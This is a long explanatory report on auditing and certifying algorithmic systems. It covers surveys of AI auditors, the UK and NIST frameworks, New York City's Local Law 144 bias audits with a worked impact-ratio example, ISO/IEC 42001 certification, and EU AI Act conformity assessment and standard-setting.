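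Raji, Xu and colleagues draw a warning about scope from audits of companies' environmental and social records, where criteria are often so loose that a certificate means little. A narrow test can also mislead. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, based on a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. An accuracy test doesn't cover the main legal complaint against Clearview, which was about how it had collected images of people's faces.

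**Independence.** Two companies that sell software for screening job applicants had shown the problems that can arise when companies pay for their own audits. One of them, pymetrics, funded an audit of its product, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper. When the company marketed this as a "third-party audit", other researchers protested in an open letter. Critics accused the other company, HireVue, of misrepresenting its audit, and readers of the report had to accept a non-disclosure agreement.

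In every established system that Raji, Xu and colleagues examined, auditors could see confidential information, for example through a right to enter premises and inspect records, but AI auditors often had no such access. In the survey, 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of those without a contract lacked data or technical access they needed, while no internal auditor did. The first two groups had at most 16 and 11 people respectively, so only the broad difference deserves much weight. A journalist who audits systems also told the researchers that collecting data from websites might break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. A federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination didn't violate the act, but other courts disagreed about the act's reach.

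Some audits succeed without inside access. Gender Shades did, and so did an investigation by journalists at ProPublica, who showed that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. In both cases, outsiders could get the system's results. In the loan example, nobody outside the bank has a list of its refusals, so an auditor of a system like that probably needs either the bank's cooperation or a legal right to the records.

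Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standard framework and set of tools. About three-quarters checked a system's accuracy and its training data, while about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company, worried that requiring audits without defining them would attract sham auditors. Cathy O'Neil, who ran another, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. Accrediting auditors was among the least popular of 13 policy options, though the paper recommends considering it.

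The survey's evidence is strongest on follow-up. Among the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the system's owner never made. Nearly two-thirds had no commitment from the owner to fix problems by a set date, and just over half could not require changes before launch. Most auditors supported publication in principle, but when the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their work, only four supplied any results. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented it.

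Many audits never start, and the auditors ranked companies' reluctance and the cost of the work as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to know about discrimination, because knowing about it could make the company liable. O'Neil thought companies would agree to audits only under pressure from regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity, and said that at the time they faced only reputational risk, and only sometimes.

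About 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems. Lawmakers had already begun to require them. New York City passed its rule on hiring tools in 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, required independent audits of the largest online platforms.

The argument about who should audit had less effect. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by established audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) was still arguing for bringing researchers and civil society into Europe's audit system.

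### Britain plans a market

The UK's 2021 roadmap treated assurance mainly as an industry to build. CDEI drew on published research, workshops, interviews and pilot projects, some of which involved private companies and researchers from University College London. It also drew on its work with public bodies in recruitment, policing and defence. In its account of these methods, CDEI describes the people it consulted as expert researchers and practitioners but does not name them, so readers cannot tell which recommendations came from a workshop and which from CDEI's own staff.

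The roadmap set six priorities: demand for assurance, a competitive market to supply it, technical standards, a trustworthy profession, regulation that assessors can check against, and independent research. On most of these CDEI found little in place. Demand was limited and came mainly from companies worried about their reputation. The market was fragmented and served developers more than anyone else. Many standards projects were under way, but few were producing the kinds of standard an assessor could use.

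CDEI hoped that Britain would have a thriving assurance industry within five years, perhaps worth billions of pounds. Its model was cyber security, which employed 43,000 people in Britain in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because a company that neglects cyber security may lose its own money and data, whereas an unfair loan model harms applicants, and the bank may never notice. Without rules that make the bank care, demand for assurance could stay low however good the services are.

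The roadmap had some practical results. CDEI said in *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021) that it would help to pilot an AI Standards Hub, which now exists. It also put management standards among its highest priorities because organisations can get certified against them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is such a standard, although international committees wrote it and little of the credit belongs to the roadmap.

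CDEI thought it was too early to choose between accrediting assurance firms, accrediting individuals and creating a chartered profession like accountancy. The government took up the question again in its 2025 roadmap. The five years CDEI allowed for its vision end in December 2026.

### NIST's drafts and the comments on them

The US process is much better documented. In a defence act for the 2021 fiscal year, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency asked for written views in July 2021 and then held its first workshop.

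| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Concept paper |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop, held online |
| 29 April 2022 | Deadline for comments on the initial draft |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft |
| 29 September 2022 | Deadline for comments on the second draft |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

The framework divides risk management into four functions. For the bank in the loan example, "Map" would mean working out whom the system could harm and how, "Measure" would mean testing for those harms, and "Manage" would mean deciding what to do about them. "Govern" covers who is responsible for the other three functions, and NIST moved it to first place in the second draft because it affects them all. That draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) states that the framework is neither a checklist nor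 a compliance mechanism. It can help an auditor decide what to look for, but the auditor needs to get pass marks from somewhere else.

NIST posted recordings of the second workshop and published the written comments it received, so readers can partly compare what people asked for with what changed.

The clearest change concerns the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. The initial draft sorted them into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework*, participants in the second workshop repeatedly raised the need for common language and definitions. In a written comment on the initial draft, one respondent questioned these categories, pointing out that safety can be both a guiding principle and something engineers test.

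The second draft dropped the three classes. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) reports, it had a single list of seven qualities with none ranked above the others:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- fair, with bias managed
- secure and resilient
- transparent and accountable
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced

NIST said that the new draft reflected the workshop discussions and the comments, without linking the change to either. Commenters also disagreed about the original scheme, which the Bipartisan Policy Center had called comprehensive. Outside criticism probably contributed to the change, but the record doesn't show whether the workshop had any effect beyond that of the written comments.

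A smaller change went the other way. The initial draft told organisations to plan responses to all the risks they had listed, but the second draft mentioned only "the most significant risks". In its comments, UC Berkeley asked NIST to cover every identified risk again. Under the second draft, if the bank found twelve risks and ranked them mainly by likelihood, it might plan for the top four and overlook a rare but disastrous failure. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had already asked for more emphasis on low-probability risks. Version 1.0 nevertheless limited the instruction to risks that an organisation considers high priority.

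NIST also kept "accountable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in version 1.0, although Chris McClean had objected to the word in notes he wrote for the consultancy Avanade on the second draft. He argued that it cannot describe an AI system, because only a person or an organisation can take the blame when something goes wrong. His point matters in practice to an auditor, because no test of the loan model will reveal who at the bank has to answer for its refusals.

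## New York City's compulsory bias audits, from 2021

NIST's framework was voluntary, but New York City made bias audits compulsory for some hiring software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial systems. The city's earlier, troubled efforts had dealt with algorithms used by its own agencies, which were also the subject of AI Now's 2018 proposals.

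The law requires employers to have a hiring tool audited, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, but it doesn't ban biased tools. Publicity was meant to discourage their use, since job seekers could avoid employers with bad results, and employers would want to buy fairer software.

### Which tools and which auditors

The details are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that helps to screen people for a job or a promotion by producing a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A computer must have worked out, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much. The employer must also use the output in one of these ways:

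- as the only factor in the decision
- as a factor that counts for more than any other
- to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including by a person

The department's slides for its *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) give an example of software overruling recruiters. The recruiters choose ten people to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit". The law applies even if a person makes the final hiring decision weeks later.

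The middle condition is easy to avoid. Suppose a retailer combines a software score with a recruiter's score. The retailer needs an audit if the software's score counts for 60% of the total, but not if each score counts for half. Applicants face the same software in both cases, and a recruiter who sees the software's score first may follow it.

The law places the duty on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the vendor, although the vendor usually built the tool and may hold the data. Employers with the same tool can share one audit of their pooled records, but an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records. The auditor can use test data only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant result.

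An independent auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still pay for the audit, and the rule's definition of an auditor doesn't require any training, licence or accreditation.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rates and impact ratios. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

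### Working out an impact ratio

The **selection rate** is the share of a group that moves forward in the hiring process, or that the tool puts in a given class. For tools that give scores, auditors use the **scoring rate**, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The **impact ratio** is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for intersectional categories, which combine the two.

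In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply for jobs at a chain of clinics, and software decides who gets an interview. To keep the table short, the example includes only Black and white applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 560 | 288 | 51.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 440 | 199 | 45.2% | 0.88 |
| White applicants | 700 | 358 | 51.1% | 1.00 |
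| Black applicants | 300 | 129 | 43.0% | 0.84 |
| White men | 400 | 208 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50.0% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 160 | 80 | 50.0% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 140 | 49 | 35.0% | 0.67 |

Black women have a selection rate of 35%, and white men have the highest rate, 52%, so the impact ratio for Black women is 35 ÷ 52, or 0.67. The impact ratios for sex alone and race alone are much closer to 1, because white women and Black men are selected nearly as often as white men.

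US employment law has a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and may attract the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles such cases. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark at all. The clinics could publish the 0.67 and carry on. One of the city's own worked examples, for a tool that scores "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and nothing in the rule would stop that employer from using the tool. (The group has only 12 people, so one person more or less above the median changes its rate by eight points.)

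The ratio also doesn't measure how well the software chooses staff. Software that picked interviewees at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group, and so might software that judged nurses on something irrelevant to the job. The categories don't include age or disability, so the clinics' software could reject everyone over 55 without changing the ratios, provided it did so evenly across sex and race.

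When the impact ratio is based on the scoring rate, a group could also have a ratio of 1.00 even though none of its members got an interview. This could happen if the clinics interviewed only the 50 highest scorers out of 1,000, and half the group scored above the median but nobody in it reached the top 50.

Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing strong conclusions from a handful of people, but it hides how the smallest minorities fare. In the published audits that *Null Compliance* examined, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

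### Two hearings and a narrow definition

The department published its first draft of the rule in September 2022 and held a public hearing on 4 November. It published a second draft in December, held a hearing on 23 January 2023, and adopted the final rule in April. Employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups commented on both drafts. The department listed its changes after each round but did not say who had asked for them, so readers have to judge from the text who benefited from the changes.

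Employers gained the most. The second draft changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", and the final version exempts software that informs a decision without dominating it. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) blame industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. Employers remained responsible for the audit, however, even when they lease the software and can't examine how it works.

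The law places no direct duty on vendors, and its definition of a covered tool excludes software that only translates or transcribes. An earlier version of the rule covered only tools whose inputs and settings a computer had refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are ways of checking a model on examples it hasn't learned from. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023) explains that the final rule dropped this condition and so covered more tools.

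Dropping it was the clearest gain for civil society in the definition, whoever had asked for the change. The research institute Data & Society had called for more protection for job seekers in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The gain was limited because the law still covers only tools that dominate the decision. Groves and colleagues also say that the definition restricts the law to deep learning. That seems too strong, since the rule covers any technique in which a computer sets some of the weights, including ordinary statistical regression. They are right that it excludes a formula whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person means to discriminate.

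Vilda Vera Mayuga, who ran the department at the time, testified that it also held roundtables with the audit industry, business groups and civil rights advocates (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The slides for the audit industry's meeting date from May 2023, after the department had adopted the rule, so the department could use that meeting to explain the definition but not to change it. In the slides, it advised employers to keep records of every electronic hiring tool and to consult experts on whether their tools met the technical part of the definition, though the employer would still make that decision.

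### What researchers found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results show little about low-paid work. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices emailed to applicants.

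The audits that did appear were surprisingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Hiring software may be fairer than its critics think, but employers may also withhold bad results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its report down before the students began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

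An employer's lawyers could have a sound reason for such a decision. The penalty for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a poor ratio on a public website could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. (It's unclear whether the law counts violations by tool, job posting or applicant, so the real maximum could be higher.) *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers published selectively, but its figures are what one would expect if they did.

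Publishing the audits also did little to help applicants. None of the reports explained the results well enough for a job seeker to act on them, and students had trouble telling audits apart from privacy notices and diversity statements. The reports have been more useful to researchers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the documents that employers had produced under the law.

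Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors with published reports declined. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. In nine interviews, they called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to deal with because clients cared about it. They also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, which is unsurprising because the city's rule doesn't require auditors to have any qualification.

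The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's summary of the project reports that only around 20 employers in the city were found to have completed and published an audit. People who sell audits would benefit from a broader law, so their opinion of its scope needs some caution, but the Cornell search didn't depend on them and supports the same conclusion.

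### Enforcement from 2023 to 2026

The department waited for complaints, which was unlikely to work well because applicants can't complain about software that the employer hasn't disclosed. Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had received few complaints. She said it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, and described its approach as "education-first".

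The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a critical review of this work on 2 December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, when the department received only two complaints about hiring tools (Hoodline, 2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the main findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

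The potential problems may not be violations, and a check of posted audits can't show how many employers should have posted one and didn't. Still, the gap between one and 17 is too large for differing strictness to explain. The Comptroller found that department staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The lack of complaints and violations before 2025 is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

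The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector can't tell whether a score dominates recruiters' decisions without seeing how they use it.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect tougher enforcement from him, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

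A city bill from May 2026 would create a municipal AI office with an online complaint portal. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

These changes give the city more capacity, but there seem to be no reports of a penalty under Local Law 144 as of November 2026. The extent of the department's powers is also unclear. According to *Null Compliance*, the law lets the department act on complaints but not investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though mainly when discussing the city's consumer protection law. If Levine can also issue them for hiring tools, he could ask employers directly how they use the tools.

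### Why so few audits appeared

Some employers are outside the law's scope. They may have no hiring software, or may have stopped using it in New York. One company told the *Null Compliance* team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Its New York applicants no longer face an unaudited tool, but nobody has learned whether the tool was biased.

Other employers use hiring software but have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Two employers could use the same model and reach different conclusions because one gives its score slightly more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, but the replies don't show how many had no software and how many had interpreted the definition in their own favour. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. The law provides no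 formal way to challenge an employer's interpretation.

The auditors' accounts suggest that some employers break the law, either by skipping a required audit or by paying for one and hiding the result. The accounts don't show how often this happens.

Any of these explanations could account for a website with no audit, and the term "null compliance" refers to that uncertainty. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't assume the rest are breaking the law. A few of the missing audits may exist somewhere the students didn't look, since the emails turned up two more reports.

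Employers' discretion is probably the largest factor. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, so it is hard to believe that about 95% of these employers had none, and Groves and colleagues found that most companies thought their tools were exempt. But nobody has measured how many employers break the law and how many use a loophole, and the remedy depends on this. More inspectors would help against employers that break the law, but those using a loophole will stop only if the city changes the definition. A public register of every employer's hiring software, with reasons for any exemption, would make it much easier to tell the two groups apart.

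### Audits against written criteria

Even employers that comply can get very different audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also exclude some periods of past data if they disclose it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's audit firm had difficulties with the data, the metrics and the range of groups covered when it built software for these audits (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). In the clinics' case, one auditor might count interviews as selection and another job offers, so they could publish different ratios for the same applicants.

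A possible answer comes from Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They are affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that carries out audits under the law. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions, each precise enough for a clear yes or no. The method borrows from financial auditing and has five steps:

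1. The auditor learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents as evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report on which criteria the system met, with an overall result and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that states the outcome.

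Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for Local Law 144. Eight deal with the impact ratio and the decisions behind it. The clinics, for example, would have to define a positive outcome and justify choosing interviews over job offers. Three concern governance and require someone at the company to be accountable for bias, with defined duties and proof that they were carried out. The last three require an assessment of the risks of bias.

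The law requires only the calculations. Lam and colleagues added the other criteria because an auditor who doesn't know how people use a tool may measure the wrong thing. They give the example of software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. If an auditor counted everyone on the list as selected, the ratio could look fine even if one group appeared mostly on later pages.

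In this version of the method, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues argue that this is more efficient and keeps auditors from judging their own work. They accept that direct testing by the auditor may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Checking documents also suits companies with an internal audit team, while a small employer that leases its software may have few documents to submit.

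Shared criteria would make audits easier to compare and let readers see what the auditor had checked. But none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio. The clinics could disclose the ratio of 0.67 for Black women, show that they had calculated it properly, and still receive a certificate. The criteria are also voluntary, so an employer that wants less scrutiny can hire an auditor who only calculates the ratios.

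## European rules, international standards and certification, from 2021

An employer in New York can hire almost anyone as its bias auditor, and two auditors can measure different things under the same law. International certification deals with both problems by having a standards body write the requirements and an accreditation body check the certifiers who apply them. A bank in Madrid can then rely on a certificate from an unfamiliar firm in Leeds if it trusts the accreditation body and knows what the standard requires.

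ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and organisations can be certified against it. The EU has been building a separate system for AI products since 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act and two European standards bodies set up a committee on AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does little to satisfy the AI Act.

### Getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

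Suppose the company that built the loan-screening system wants a certificate. It first sets the scope, which might be "development and support of credit software at the Leeds office". A narrow scope makes the audit cheaper, but customers then have to check what the certificate covers, because it may not include the company's fraud-detection product, which another team built in another city.

The developer then assesses the risks of its AI work and decides how to control them. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving people a way to report problems. The developer can leave out a control or add its own, but it must justify its choices in a document called a statement of applicability. It must also audit its own procedures and have senior managers review them.

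The certifier's audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and decide whether the developer is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might pick version 3 of the loan system and ask for its impact assessment, its test results and the name of the manager who approved its release. They also interview the engineers, who may describe a different process from the documented one.

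A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. If the auditors looked at ten releases and one had no impact assessment, they would probably record a minor nonconformity. The developer could still get its certificate once the certifier accepted its plan for fixing the problem. If none of the ten had one, the nonconformity would be major, and the certifier would have to confirm the correction before issuing the certificate. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on certification.

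The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only some of the developer's procedures, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. The developer may release several new versions of its model between visits and must apply its procedures to each, but the certifier will see only a sample.

The certificate covers how the developer manages its AI work, not how fair the loan system is. The standard sets no limit like the two-point one on the gap between men and women. The developer could decide that a ten-point gap was acceptable, record its reasons, test every version against that figure and still pass, though an auditor might challenge the reasons.

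Even so, the certificate gives a bank information it can't easily get for itself. A company that tests every version of its software and knows who approved each one is more likely to notice that the software refuses too many pensioners, and may be able to trace the fault to a particular change.

### Checking the certifiers

Certifiers are paid by the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, is meant to limit this, for example by barring them from selling advice on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that work with ISO/IEC 42001, such as what their auditors must know about AI. British workshops in 2025 and 2026 took up the separate idea of certifying individual assessors.

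The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) tests certifiers partly by sending its own staff to watch them audit real clients. During its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, UKAS did this in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, were close to finishing the process, and 12 more had applications under way.

UKAS also set up a technical committee to define "what good looks like" in this kind of certification, and planned for the certifiers in the pilot to help shape how the general rules apply to AI. The certifiers know the work best, but they were also helping to design a test they would have to pass. A published account of which certifiers failed, and why, would help outsiders judge how demanding the test is.

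The American accreditation body ANAB started earlier, granting its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accrediting the accounting firm Sensiba the following May, according to Sensiba. More accounting firms have since been accredited, including Aprio (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*).

ANAB's first accreditation came ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so accreditors had to judge the earliest certifiers' knowledge of AI without a shared standard. Certifiers can also work without accreditation. A bank that receives a certificate should therefore check whether the certifier is accredited, by which body, and whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 or only an older standard.

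### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling such a system, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. For some systems, the assessment involves a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority.

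| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed in the Act | Credit scoring, hiring, access to benefits | The developer |
| Biometrics, where the developer has fully applied the official standards | Identifying people by their faces | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometrics, where those standards are missing or the developer hasn't fully applied them | The same | A notified body |
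| Products that already fall under certain EU safety laws | Medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Under Article 43 as adopted (European Union, 2024), a public authority takes the place of the notified body when a biometric system for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions needs outside assessment.

The loan system belongs in the first row, so nobody outside the company has to examine it before it goes on sale. The developer checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. When a notified body carries out the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The loan system's mark has no such number, so a customer who knows the rule can tell that no notified body assessed it.

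*Addressing the regulatory gap* treats this self-assessment as a form of internal audit. It also points out that the Act gives researchers and civil society groups no access to a system's data or model, so they would have trouble checking the developer's conclusions later. A notified body, however, can inspect the training data and run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it.

The rules for regulated products changed in 2026. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following official standards. A manufacturer can still do this for a product that contains high-risk AI, but only if it also follows standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the AI system. The amended Act makes clear that adding an AI safety component doesn't in itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

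The Commission requests these official standards, called harmonised standards, from European standards bodies, checks the finished text, and lists those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The presumption matters even to a developer that assesses itself, because the Act is vague on important points. For instance, it requires the risks that remain after a developer has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but does not define the word. A harmonised standard could turn this requirement into specific steps and tests. Without one, the loan developer would have to choose its own interpretation and hope that the regulator agreed.

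ISO/IEC 42001 can't fill this gap. In February 2026, the European Commission said in reply to an inquiry that it had compared the standard with the Act's quality management requirements and found it unsuitable. The two differ in purpose and in how they define risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider effects on other people, so a certified developer would have some of the paperwork ready, but it would still need to show separately that it complied with the Act.

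### Late standards and a later deadline

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. A year later, none of the standards had appeared in the Official Journal.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the main requirements. Its stated reasons include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

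| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the AI Act, and the original date for credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses |
| 2 December 2026 | End of extra time for older generative systems to start marking their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for the listed high-risk uses, along with the impact assessments under Article 27 |
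| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess regulated products to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The loan developer has gained 16 months. It could gain more, because systems already on the market when the requirements begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer could release its system in November 2027 and keep selling it without a conformity assessment. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, depending on how regulators interpret "significant". If retraining the model on newer applicants doesn't count as a significant change, the loan system could stay exempt for years.

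Companies had a fair complaint about the original date, since they would have had to comply before anyone had settled the technical details. But the delay leaves loan applicants without the Act's protection for longer. It also gives the standards committee some influence over when the law takes effect, even if none of its members wanted a delay.

The Commission can write "common specifications" without the committee, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to cover the gaps. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to ensure that some kind of support is ready in time for the new dates.

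### Who writes the European standards

The committee, JTC 21, belongs to the private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which set it up in June 2021 and don't publish a list of its members. For its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used online profiles to find 143 people who said they were involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
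|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group therefore put corporate and consultancy members at 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

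In its reply of February 2026, however, the Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A task group within JTC 21 had begun surveying the members in March 2025. A year before that reply, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

The membership may have changed, but both counts could also be roughly right. If the 24 consultants are not classed as industry, 62% of the campaign group's sample comes from outside corporations. Self-employed consultants may have ticked "independent" in the survey regardless of who pays them. Neither count is a reliable census, because people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical, and the survey results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered.

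Headcounts also don't show how the committee works. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had all voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case, in which an expert defended a comment from a company colleague who represented another country.

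Groups outside big business have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. That group also reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin meant to bring more people into standards work. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group.

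The EU pays for some of this, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for their work on all kinds of standards, not only those for AI. The Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the cost of taking part and the length of the work. A large company can spare an employee for years of committee work more easily than a charity, which may have to take someone off a court case.

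The Commission argues that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Its argument holds for much of the work. A lender's engineers, for example, probably know best how to measure the gap between men's and women's approval rates. But they have no special authority to decide whether a gap of two percentage points or ten is acceptable. Earlier harmonised standards, which dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys, rarely raised such questions.

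A committee can avoid the question by standardising procedures rather than results. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the investigation, acknowledged that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could follow every prescribed step for finding bias and still sell a harmful system. The company would also have a presumption of conformity.

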